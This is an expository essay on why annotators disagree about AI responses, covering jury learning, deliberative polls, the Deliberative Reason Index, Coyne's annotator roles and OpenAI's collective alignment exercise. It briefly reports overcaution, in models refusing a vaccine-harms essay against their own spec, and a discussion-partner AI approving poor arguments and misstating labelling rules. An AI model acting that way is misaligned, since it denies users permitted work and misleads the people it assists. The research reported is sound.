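A jury model would be more informative if it predicted each juror's perceptions and weights separately. Each annotator would supply anchored ratings of the considerations, and verdicts on pairs of responses where those considerations conflict. The model would predict how much danger, usefulness and so on each juror would perceive in a new response, then combine those perceptions using that juror's own weights to predict a vote.

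The developer could then perform the swaps described earlier on a whole jury. Suppose three of 12 jurors favour the dosing advice and nine favour the referral, seven because they see twice as much danger as the first three and two because they give danger twice the weight. If all 12 saw the same danger as the first three, seven votes would change and the dosing advice would win ten to two. If all 12 instead gave danger the same weight as the first three, only two votes would change and the referral would still win, seven to five. The developer should therefore find out how dangerous the dose is before considering who sits on the jury. If two jurors saw more danger and seven gave it more weight, the developer should consider the jury's membership first, even though the original vote would be the same.

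None of the annotator models described above works this way. The nearest test is by Cao and colleagues, who exchanged perceptions and weights among AI judges, each with tens of thousands of verdicts. Most people in the toxicity data rated only about 20 comments, and individual weights can't be recovered from histories as short as those in PRISM. A test with people would need items designed for the purpose. It should also compare the predicted perceptions with the jurors' own ratings, because a wrong perception and a wrong weight can cancel out and produce the right vote.

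Describing each annotator in words is an alternative that takes fewer resources. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a language model to summarise the values that a person's past labels seem to express. These summaries kept at least 70% of the useful information in the labels, more than demographics did. A person can read a profile and disagree with it, which isn't possible with a list of numbers in an output layer. But a profile inferred from labels may describe someone as cautious when they have only overestimated a risk, so it is better to treat it as a guess to check with the annotator.

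### Who chooses the jury, and for which disputes

In jury learning, one developer may choose the jurors alone, whereas in a US court opposing sides argue over who sits on the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could seat racist jurors, deliberately or not, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions the company is responsible for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, letting the people affected object to it, and giving the public a version of the tool for trying out other juries. The published composition must not expose individual jurors, though, since a rare combination of attributes can identify someone.

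The tool also makes it easy to choose a jury because of the verdict it gives. A developer can try one composition after another on the same comment, and the tool's search for the smallest change in composition will find a jury that reverses the verdict. Most of the moderators said they wanted diverse or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. But three adjusted a group's representation according to whether they expected it to agree with other groups about what is toxic. Agreeing on the composition before anyone sees the verdicts would remove much of the temptation to choose a jury by its verdict, but it would not settle whether annotators have the authority to decide the matter.

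A jury is better suited to disputes about values than to disputes about facts. If people disagree about how much risk an adult may choose to take, they can't look up the answer, and it is reasonable to ask whose views should count and in what proportion. If they disagree about whether a dose is toxic to the liver, the answer doesn't depend on who is on the jury, although the verdict may. Gordon and colleagues suggest medicine as a future use. A jury could help a patient choose between treatments that affect quality of life in different ways, but it would be a poor way to establish what a scan shows if further tests could do so.

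Juries can help settle factual questions when jurors are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If 11 jurors each have a 60% chance of spotting a wrong dose, the majority will spot it 75% of the time. But an assertive tone can mislead many people at once, as Hosking and colleagues found with crowdworkers. If it lowers each juror's chance to 40%, the majority will spot the wrong dose only 25% of the time, and adding similar jurors will lower that rate further.

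Predicted jurors can't correct such a mistake either. If an annotator believed that a safe dose was dangerous, a model trained on their labels will keep predicting votes that reflect that belief. The annotator might change their mind after reading the evidence or hearing from someone who knows the medicine, but a developer has to ask them again to find out.

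## Testing which disagreements survive deliberation

Real annotators, unlike predicted jurors, can respond to evidence and to each other's reasons. How they respond is a clue to why they disagreed. Discussion should reduce differences in perception and reveal overlooked considerations, but people who differ only in how much weight they give each consideration have little to learn from each other.

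In the dosing example, the five annotators who chose the referral had a total of −2, however they reached it. Suppose they now see either evidence that the danger is 4 points, as the other five believe, or a reminder of the user's autonomy.

| Why they chose the referral | Total at first | After the evidence | After the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlooked autonomy | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| They see twice the danger | −2 | +2 | −2 |
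| They give danger double weight | −2 | −2 | −2 |

In real discussions, however, annotators may go along with the majority without believing it. They may also change their weights, for instance after hearing from someone who lives hours from the nearest doctor. Some may distrust the evidence and still see twice the danger. Suppose discussion settles 60% of disputes about perception and 20% of disputes about weights, and the two kinds are equally common. A surviving dispute is then twice as likely to be about weights as about perception, because 80% of disputes about weights survive and only 40% of disputes about perception do. Survival is therefore useful evidence of a difference in weights, but a developer who treated every surviving dispute as such a difference would be wrong a third of the time.

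### What crowdworkers could settle by talking

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had 316 crowdworkers classify short texts and then discuss the ones they disagreed about. One task was to decide whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. The second task has official guidelines, so many of its items have a correct answer.

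Each worker first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The groups exchanged reasons under pseudonyms in a text chat, in two rounds an hour apart. At the end, each worker privately chose a final label, with "irresolvable" as a third option. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label other than "irresolvable". Some workers dropped out, which left 206 groups split two to one and 102 split one to one.

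Groups were less likely to agree when more of their members attributed the dispute to personal taste, different definitions or contradictory features in the text. In the fitted model, the odds of agreement were about one-ninth as high when every member blamed taste as when none did. The same comparison gave odds a little under one-quarter as high for definitions, and likewise for contradictory features. Workers who reached agreement often said that someone had pointed out a detail they had overlooked or exposed a false assumption.

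This fits the prediction, since taste is the closest of these explanations to a difference in weights. But the model used explanations that workers gave after the discussion, and someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers may well attribute the disagreement to taste. The comparison between tasks doesn't support the prediction, because groups were no more likely to agree about the sentences, where many items had a correct answer, than about sarcasm.

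There is better evidence that reasons matter, and not just the knowledge that others disagree. The researchers had 26 other workers reconsider their labels after seeing how their group had voted, and 24 more reconsider without any new information. On the 25 sentences with a known answer, labels became significantly more accurate only among workers who had discussed the sentences. Similarly, *AI can help humans find common ground* (Tessler, 2024) reports that groups became less divided after an AI mediator drafted statements from their opinions and revised them in response to criticism, but not after only sharing their opinions. People who endorse the same statement may still weigh its reasons differently, so this doesn't show which source of disagreement the mediator reduced.

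It is harder to tell how much the crowdworkers conformed. In groups split two to one, everyone ended up accepting the majority's label in about half the cases. Schaekermann and colleagues take this as evidence that their procedure discouraged people from following the majority. But the other half includes cases that stayed unresolved. If, for example, the majority won half of all cases, the minority won a tenth and the rest stayed unresolved, the majority would have won five out of every six resolved cases. The pay may also have encouraged agreement, because workers could earn a 50-cent bonus on a case only if the whole group chose the correct answer.

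Groups also agreed more often when one member wrote much more than another, and when these groups agreed, they were more likely to agree on the right answer. Perhaps talkative workers often persuaded the others by having the best argument rather than by wearing them down.

### Separate remedies for ambiguity and disagreement

Discussion may be a waste of time if people are unsure of their own answers. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, distinguish ambiguity, where individuals are unsure how to rate an item, from disagreement, where they are sure of different ratings. Instead of a single rating, each rater marks a range of ratings they would accept, from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement depends on how little the ranges overlap:

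$$M_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \big[\,o_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\,\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of raters and $o_{ij}$ is the share of rater $i$'s range that rater $j$'s range covers. Wide ranges overlap more by chance, so the formula subtracts the width of $j$'s range, which is roughly the overlap we would expect if $j$ had placed it at random.

Suppose one rater accepts anything from 0.1 to 0.3 and another accepts anything from 0.6 to 0.8. Ambiguity is 0.2, and disagreement is 0.2 because the ranges don't overlap. If both raters instead accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity is 0.6 and disagreement is −0.4. If asked for a single number, the second pair might still answer 0.3 and 0.7 and appear to disagree, although each would accept the other's answer.

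The researchers tested remedies for ambiguity and disagreement on 50 pairs of words, rated for similarity, and 50 Wikipedia comments, rated for toxicity. To reduce ambiguity, they supplied context, such as the comment that someone was replying to. To reduce disagreement, they had 40 workers discuss items in small groups and write guidelines to prevent similar disputes. One guideline was that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic. Separate sets of 25 workers then rated the items with no help, with context, or with the guidelines.

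| Remedy, and the items it was meant for | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Context, most ambiguous tenth of items | 21.4% less ambiguity | 25.7% less ambiguity |
| Guidelines, most disputed tenth of items | 22.2% less disagreement | 11.2% less disagreement |

Items with extreme scores tend to score less extremely the second time, whatever happens in between. But neither remedy significantly reduced the problem it wasn't meant for, so this tendency is probably not the whole explanation. Each tenth is only five items, though, and across all 50 items the guidelines made no significant difference to disagreement. In a simulation that applied each remedy only where it seemed needed, both problems shrank slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

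On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines also made raters less sure of their answers. Chen and Zhang suggest that people began to consider kinds of similarity they hadn't thought of before, such as the link between a cause and its effect. If so, people who confidently disagree may at first all become unsure when they learn about a consideration they had overlooked.

The people who rated the items with guidelines had not taken part in the discussions, so they were applying rules that others had written, much like the annotators who agreed about hateful Twitter posts once they had detailed guidelines. The experiment gives a good reason to check whether annotators are unsure before asking them to debate, but it can't show how debate affects their perceptions or weights.

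### Discussing a label with an AI

Bringing annotators together at the same time is expensive, so Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, replaced the other annotators with a language model. Each of 133 people labelled one review and one sentence from the 2018 study. They then discussed each label with Claude 3 Haiku, which had instructions to question their reasoning Socratically and not to bring in outside knowledge. Afterwards they could change their labels.

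People changed 23.85% of their labels on the sentences, compared with 7.63% in the 2018 data. On sarcasm, they changed 6.15%, compared with 11.44% in the 2018 data, but this difference could be due to chance. On sentences with a known answer, accuracy rose from 53.52% to 64.79%, compared with a rise from 47.16% to 48.86% in the 2018 data. The 2018 rise understates the effect of human discussion because it includes cases where too few people disagreed for a discussion to take place.

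The gain in accuracy was also modest, from 38 to 46 correct labels out of 71 (53.5% to 64.8%), and may partly reflect a general shift towards answering "not expressed". Most of the original mistakes were labels saying that a sentence stated a relationship when it didn't, and someone who always answered "not expressed" would have been right 63.4% of the time. The AI sometimes pushed people towards that answer by wrongly telling them that a relationship had to be explicit, and it told one participant that "Relationship is Not Expressed" was the more accurate label. The study had no group that reconsidered without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from this shift.

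Participants also became more confident. They were very sure of 57.52% of their labels before the conversation and 85.34% after it. But the AI's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and some people complained that it accepted poor arguments. An annotator's added confidence may therefore come simply from the AI's approval.

The conversations were more useful for finding out which features people base their labels on. One participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The AI asked whether a plain title would have changed that judgement, and the participant said it would. The answer to such a question can identify the feature that made the difference, but an AI can't share a second annotator's experience or evidence unless someone provides it.

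Some researchers go further and have AI agents argue on people's behalf. Prabhu (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, found that such agents shifted policies towards the preferences of the people they represented, but had more influence when instructed to be more verbose or less cooperative. Most of the 746 people who tried the process would rather have taken part themselves. Diagnosing a disagreement requires people's own participation, because an agent's change of position doesn't show that the person it represents has learned anything.

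### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after a balanced briefing and moderated discussion. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2023 to find out how people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted AI to behave.

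The first step is to recruit and survey a sample. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 adults, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It assigned 3,974 to the forum and 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the surveys but not deliberate. YouGov's panels consist of people who signed up for surveys, so this was not a strictly random sample of the public. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education.

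Participants then received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, that gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over a weekend, they discussed the proposals in small groups by video. Moderation software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened if anyone was uncivil. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in sessions for everyone. Finally, participants answered the survey again on their own. They didn't have to reach a joint verdict, so nobody had to give way for the group to finish.

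People's opinions may change between two surveys because of the news, or because they answer carelessly, so the change among participants has to be compared with the change in the control group:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{participants}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{controls}}$$

If support for a proposal rose by 12 points among participants and 5 points among controls, the estimated effect of deliberating would be 7 points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without deliberation. In the 2023 forum, 1,545 people completed the process (38.9% of those invited to deliberate) and 1,108 completed the control surveys (73.8% of those invited to the control group). People who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may also be more willing than most to change their minds about them.

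### What the Stanford forums asked about AI

The 2023 forum discussed model behaviour. One set of proposals was about whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations to improve its service. The table shows the share of American participants in favour.

| A chatbot should use past conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | 43.7% | 34.0% |
| If the user is informed | 67.2% | 74.5% |
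| If the user is informed and can see and delete them | 67.3% | 78.0% |

The proposals differ by one condition at a time, so comparing support for them shows which considerations matter to people. After the forum, informing the user added 40.5 points of support, and letting the user see and delete the conversations added only another 3.5. An annotation study could also vary responses one feature at a time.

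Support for a proposal can rise without opposition shrinking much. In Germany, the share who wanted chatbots that provide information to be predictable rather than edgy rose from 63.2% to 75.0% after deliberation. The share who disagreed hardly changed, from 10.4% to 9.7%, while the share who answered "do not know" fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Most of the increase probably came from people forming an opinion for the first time. Preferences also depended on the chatbot's purpose. In the United States, 75.8% ended up wanting predictable answers from chatbots that provide information, but 49.3% wanted unpredictable and edgy answers from chatbots meant for amusement. Giving predictability the same weight for both purposes would therefore misrepresent many of these people.

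Chang and colleagues also report that people who had never used chatbots were generally more cautious than people who had, and that the two groups generally moved towards each other. We would expect this convergence if the gap came from differences in knowledge, but conformity could also produce it. All these figures compare participants before and after the forum, so the comparison with the control group is a better guide to the effect of deliberation itself.

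In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, attended by 503 people from India and the United States. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. In both countries, they preferred agents that adapt to the user's culture, but by asking the user rather than guessing from location or language.

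These results also concern how AI systems should behave. The finding on safeguards may reveal one source of disagreement. Requiring approval makes a harmful mistake less likely but doesn't make the harm matter less, so people who changed their answer because of it were probably worried about the size of the risk rather than opposed to such agents on principle. But both summaries describe the findings only in words, without reporting how many people changed their minds or how the control group answered.

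Another Stanford poll, from October 2025, dealt only with policy. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, in areas such as housing and healthcare. Control groups of 273 and 67 people answered the surveys without deliberating. The law doesn't cover generative AI, and an opinion about who should be liable for a faulty algorithm is little help in deciding which of two chatbot responses is better.

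Even in the forums on model behaviour, the questions were about general proposals. Two people can agree that a chatbot should be inoffensive by default and still disagree about whether a particular joke is offensive.

### Agreeing on considerations but not on conclusions

Counting how many people changed their minds is a poor measure of a discussion. People may change their minds because they gave in, or because a group of like-minded people talked each other into a more extreme view. Others may keep their opinion but understand for the first time why someone else rejects it. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that takes people's reasons into account.

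Participants complete the same two exercises before and after deliberating. They arrange 20 to 40 statements about the issue from the one they most agree with to the one they most disagree with, and they rank a handful of options for what to do. For each pair of participants $i$ and $j$, the researchers calculate the correlation between their answers on the statements, $c_{ij}$, and between their rankings of the options, $p_{ij}$. If we plot each pair on a graph with these two correlations as its axes, the pair's distance from the diagonal is

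$$d_{ij} = \frac{|c_{ij} - p_{ij}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A distance of zero means two people agree about what to do exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. The index combines the distances for all pairs into a group score, which is about 0 for a random pattern and higher for a more consistent group. In the invented example below, two people at first agree on the considerations but not on the options.

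| | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| After, if they come to rank the options alike | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| After, if they find that they disagree on the considerations | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.07 |

In the last row, neither person has changed their ranking, so a count of changed opinions would be zero, but they now know what they disagree about. The index scores this as highly as agreement because it doesn't measure consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer had earlier used the term "metaconsensus" for agreement on which considerations are relevant, which people can reach while still disagreeing about what to do.

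The clearest case in the study is a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, who discussed the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The five options ranged from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed more about the considerations than about the options, and the group's index was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers for keeping the jurors from applying considerations they shared. After the discussion, the index was 0.49, and the jurors agreed about as much on the options as on the considerations.

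The index rose in 16 of 19 forums. Taking part in a forum raised a participant's score by 0.113 on average, which is substantial on a measure that usually lies between 0 and 1. Activities that prepared the group to deliberate had the largest effect of the features studied, adding 0.076 for each step on a five-level scale. At the higher levels, participants wrote their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did no better than shorter ones. In a Swedish study with a control group, the index rose substantially in both groups that deliberated but not among people who only answered the surveys.

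### Objections to the index

One worry is that the index also rises when people simply conform on both the options and the considerations. If they conform only on the options, the distances grow and the index falls, which is an advantage over counting changed opinions. Niemeyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and reply that pairs who still disagreed on both options and considerations also moved closer to the diagonal, which conformity wouldn't explain. They add that people answered in private and so gained nothing by pretending. Privacy is a good answer to the charge that participants hid their views, but a weaker one to the possibility that a confident speaker changed what others sincerely believed, for good reasons or bad.

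The index can also rise because certain participants leave. In one forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants walked out after realising their views wouldn't prevail, and the index rose after they left. Of the 722 people who deliberated, the main analysis covers 387 who answered the surveys. A poll should therefore compare the same people before and after, and report who dropped out.

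The index's treatment of trade-offs is a more serious problem for diagnosing annotators. Suppose two annotators agree on every statement about the dosing advice: that it is useful, that it respects the user and that it could hurt someone. They choose different responses because one gives danger twice as much weight. Their agreement is 1 on the considerations and −1 on the options, so their distance is 1.41, the largest possible. Under the index, this counts as reasoning badly together, even though each annotator has a coherent view and may understand the other perfectly.

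The choice of statements can fix this or make it worse. Niemeyer and colleagues intend the considerations to include people's priorities, so one could add a statement such as "Preventing harm matters more than respecting a user's choice". The two annotators would disagree about it, and the distance would shrink. But it would be one of 20 or more statements, and the correlation treats them all the same way. A few decisive priorities can easily have little effect on the correlation when everyone agrees on many other statements.

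The distances may therefore be more useful for comparing pairs of annotators than as a score for the group. When two annotators agree about the considerations but not about the responses, they may weigh the considerations differently, or one of them may not have thought through what the considerations imply. The second explanation becomes more likely if discussion resolves the disagreement, as in the Queensland case, while a difference in weights becomes more likely if the disagreement persists. Annotators should rank at least four responses, as in OpenAI's CoVal study, because the correlation between two rankings of only two responses is always 1 or −1.

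### A poll on disputed AI responses

None of the studies described here tested which of the three sources of disagreement over an AI response survives deliberation. The Stanford forums drew on broad samples of the public but asked about general proposals. The crowdworkers judged particular items, but the researchers didn't measure their perceptions and weights. The Deliberative Reason Index compares people's considerations with their conclusions but doesn't distinguish how strongly they perceive a consideration from how much it counts to them. A suitable poll would combine parts of all three approaches.

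The test would begin with responses that annotators had disagreed about and had judged the same way again in a retest. In the first survey, each participant would privately give a verdict and their reasons, then give anchored ratings of the considerations they had mentioned. They would also judge more pairs in which the considerations conflict, and nobody would discuss these pairs later.

An ordinary deliberative poll gives everyone the same briefing, experts and discussion. If opinions change, the results won't show which of these changed them. Randomly assigning participants to different parts would help separate their effects.

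| What participants receive between the surveys | What a change of verdict would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Unstable answers |
| How other people voted | Conformity |
| Evidence about the response, such as the risks of the dose | A difference in perception |
| Considerations that other people raised | An overlooked consideration |
| The full briefing and discussion | Any of these, or a change in weights |

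The first row is the baseline for the others. The evidence must not include arguments about what matters, and the list of considerations must not include facts or vote counts. Changes in the ratings are a further check. If evidence about the dose changes someone's verdict but not their danger rating, a difference in perception was probably not the reason.

The pairs that nobody discussed would help detect changes in weights. If people who took part in the full discussion choose the safer response on these pairs more often than they did before, while their ratings of danger stay the same, they have probably come to give danger more weight. Each person gives too few verdicts to estimate their individual weights, but verdicts from several hundred people can show whether the average has moved. A third survey some weeks later would show whether the new verdicts last, since people who merely went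 along with their group may return to their old ones.

Such a poll would have to be large. About 32% of answers changed in the three-day retest described earlier, so suppose that 30% of people change their verdict on a given item without any help and 40% change it after receiving evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each condition needs about 360 people. The discussion condition needs about 520, because members of the same group influence one another. This assumes groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between members' answers, which multiplies the number needed by 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The five conditions together would need nearly 2,000 people, four times as many as the November 2025 forum.

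The four conditions without discussion could share the same 360 people, which would reduce the total to about 880. Each person would judge four disputed items and receive evidence on one, vote counts on another, a list of considerations on a third and nothing on the fourth, with the items assigned at random. The items should be about unrelated subjects, because a reminder about autonomy in a medical question could otherwise affect how someone judges the next item.

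## Choosing a remedy for each kind of disagreement

A developer who knows why annotators disagree about a response still has to choose a remedy. They can work through the questions below in order, have the annotators judge the response again after each remedy, and ask the next question only about any disagreement that remains.

| Question | Remedy if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Do annotators change their answers on a retest, or read the question differently? | Set unstable answers aside, or reword the question |
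| Did some annotators overlook a consideration? | Show it to everyone and ask again |
| Do some annotators reject a consideration that others count? | Decide in the instructions or specification whether it counts |
| Do annotators see different amounts of the same quality? | Supply evidence, ask experts or clarify the definition |
| Do annotators weigh the same considerations differently? | Set a default, permit several behaviours or offer a personal setting |

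The order matters because a cause can look like one listed further down the table. In the example of annotators A and B, leaving brevity off the list made B seem to care little about usefulness.

A developer can skip a remedy if the swap described earlier shows that the remedy wouldn't change anyone's verdict. A and B, for instance, would still disagree after seeing evidence about caution. If the data doesn't support any diagnosis, the developer should keep the individual votes and choose an interim policy that is easy to reverse.

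### Overlooked and rejected considerations

Suppose the dosing advice ends with a note recommending a lower dose for people with liver disease, and three of the annotators who chose the referral never read that far. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked reading through mouse movements and found that annotators tend to skip the later part of a response, especially one they go on to reject. It suggests adding comprehension questions about the end of each response. Some annotators may have stopped reading because they had already made up their minds, so the developer has to ask them to read the note and choose again to find out whether it changes their choice.

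All ten annotators should see the note, along with any overlooked considerations in favour of the referral. If only the five who chose the referral see the note, only they will have a new reason to switch, and the second vote will favour the dosing advice partly because of how the developer ran it.

Reminders don't help when annotators have thought about a consideration and rejected it. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Some annotators might mark down a response that ignores the ethics of selling tobacco, while others might think the assistant has no reason to raise the subject. Somebody has to decide whether the ethics should affect the rating. OpenAI has decided that they shouldn't, and its example treats a response that dwells on the need to justify the company ethically as a violation.

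Such a rule makes the annotation prescriptive, and Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to document which approach they used. Otherwise, later users of the data may think the annotators shared an opinion when they were following the rule.

The right decision also depends on what was wrong with the old instructions. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) looked at scenarios in which OpenAI's models disagreed with one another and often broke the Model Spec. In some, the Spec's principles contradicted each other. In others, a principle such as neutrality could reasonably be read in several ways. A contradiction needs a rule about which principle prevails, while an example may be enough to show how to read an ambiguous principle. OpenAI's rule against lying does some of both, since it mentions the conflict with being warm and tells the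 model to be polite without telling white lies.

Agreement after a rewrite doesn't prove that people are following the new rule. In another scenario from the same study, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the refusals violated several of the Spec's principles.

### Differences in perception

If annotators disagree about how dangerous a dose is, a pharmacist can check it. Collecting more votes is a poor substitute for checking. For example, in *EDDA-Coordinata* (2026), a project on historical geographic coordinates, annotators reviewed the cases where their labels differed. For coordinates of single points, they settled 72 of 81 cases by choosing the more accurate label, but in the other nine both labels were wrong. For coordinates of areas, both were wrong in six of 42 cases. Choosing between the two labels could not have produced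 the right answer in those 15 cases.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends fact-checking and expert labels where annotators tend to prefer fluent wrong answers. Experts should be asked for facts rather than overall verdicts. For example, a pharmacist can answer the question about danger by estimating how many of 1,000 users would come to harm. If the pharmacist simply picks the referral, that choice also reflects a personal view of how much danger is acceptable, and pharmacists have no special expertise on that.

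When annotators mean different things by "dangerous", such as how likely harm is or how severe it would be, a clearer definition may resolve the dispute. But it can also lead people to agree on the wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had AI models decide which rules an automated checker could verify, then gave them a fuller definition with a decision procedure and worked examples. On regulatory text, the models disagreed less but moved away from the correct answers. On a set of rules for AI agents, they still disagreed on 33% of the rules, and about half of those were rules they had not disputed before. A developer should therefore test a new definition for accuracy on items with known answers, as well as for agreement.

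Fixing definitions before the main round of annotation takes less work than fixing them later. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 pilot items to find ambiguities and missing rules, after which five people labelled each item. The paper treats the remaining disagreement as genuine, partly because all five people gave different labels on only about 1% of items. This is weak evidence, because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time. Asking annotators to restate the definition would better test whether they share it.

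### Differences in weights

Now suppose all ten annotators agree on the facts about the dose and see the same danger, but five give the danger twice as much weight as the others do. Looking up more facts won't settle this disagreement. The developer can respond in three ways, each suited to different circumstances.

A stated default is suitable when the assistant has to act before it knows what the user wants. For example, it might give the standard dose with a warning unless the user asks for something else. OpenAI has a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can change. The model can infer from context that a user wants a different tone, but it needs an explicit instruction to depart from truthfulness or objectivity.

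Permitting several behaviours means accepting both responses and penalising neither. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to represent diverse preferences can lose that diversity if they finally select one of several acceptable answers. Permitting several behaviours works better for jokes than for medical advice, because two people who ask the same medical question may reasonably object to getting different answers.

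A personal setting works best when the consequences fall mainly on the person who chooses it. An adult who prefers referrals can have them with little effect on anyone else. But if the question is about a child's medicine, the child bears the risk of a setting someone else chose.

Under each option, someone still has to choose the default, the acceptable range or the available settings. The annotators' role determines whether their votes should bind that person.

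### Coyne's three roles for annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge themselves. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think it is mistaken.

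Suppose the designers give usefulness, autonomy and danger equal weight, so they favour the dosing advice, but an annotator gives danger double weight and chooses the referral. How to treat that vote depends on the annotator's role.

| Annotator's role | Standing of the vote for the referral | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | An error | Corrects the label and explains the policy |
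| Gives evidence about facts | Irrelevant to whether the dose is correct | Asks about the dose separately |
| Gives evidence about preferences | One observation of how people weigh danger | Reports the share of people who agree |
| Holds authority | A legitimate vote | Counts it, even if the designers disagree |

The annotators' role also affects who should annotate and how to check their work. Designers who want annotators to extend their judgement can test them against the designers' own labels. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and used agreement with them below 75% as a reason to screen people out. If annotators hold authority, the same screening would wrongly exclude people for disagreeing with the designers. Low agreement between annotators wouldn't indicate poor work in that case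 either, because a representative group should differ as much as the public does.

According to Coyne, annotators gain authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the designers agree to be bound by them. Jury learning, which Coyne cites as an example of the authority role, fits these conditions poorly because the developer chooses the jurors and predicts their votes instead of collecting them.

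Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. They can provide evidence about facts, such as whether a dosage is correct, or about community standards, such as whether a word is offensive. On an assistant's tone, they can follow the designers' judgement, since the company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks. For political controversies, Coyne favours giving annotators authority, even over whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Their vote would decide only whether the assistant answers, since it can't change who won.

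The dosing question therefore has a factual part, which pharmacists can answer, and a part about acceptable risk, which either the designers or a representative panel could decide. Leaving the decision about risk to the designers makes it clear who is responsible if someone is harmed, but a panel has a better claim to speak for the people who live with the policy. Coyne's framework has no general rule for choosing between them, and someone in one of the three roles also has to decide how to resolve conflicts between values.

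Annotators can also disagree because they understand their role differently. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instruction didn't specify whose standard to apply. One annotator might follow company policy, another might guess what most people think, and a third might follow their own conscience. Coyne suggests that this partly explains low agreement in the field. The paper doesn't test this idea experimentally, but a developer can easily ask annotators whose view they were giving before concluding that they weigh considerations differently.

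### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In August 2025, OpenAI published the survey whose prompts CoVal later reused. About 1,000 people ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. To compare their views with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec.

When GPT-5 Thinking was the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

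The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. That model had trained on data related to human preferences, which may have moved its rankings closer to people's than the text alone would. An 80% average could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or that a fifth of the people disagreed with all of them, and those situations need very different remedies. OpenAI focused on shared preferences and left disagreement among participants for future work.

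The company used two methods to turn the gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In the first, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

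OpenAI then sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. A proposal is a clarification if participants want something that the Spec's principles already support but its wording leaves open, and a change of principle if the principles don't support what they want. This resembles the distinction between unclear instructions and a real difference in views, although a change of principle could come from any of the three sources of disagreement.

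After internal review, the company adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected others:

- **Adopted.** The Spec had allowed "general" persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. OpenAI reworded this to cover content for an unspecified or broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party.
- **Deferred.** Many participants supported erotica for consenting adults. This matched the company's earlier intentions, but it wanted more research and product work on safeguards first.
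- **Rejected.** Many participants favoured allowing more tailored political content, but the company cited the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.

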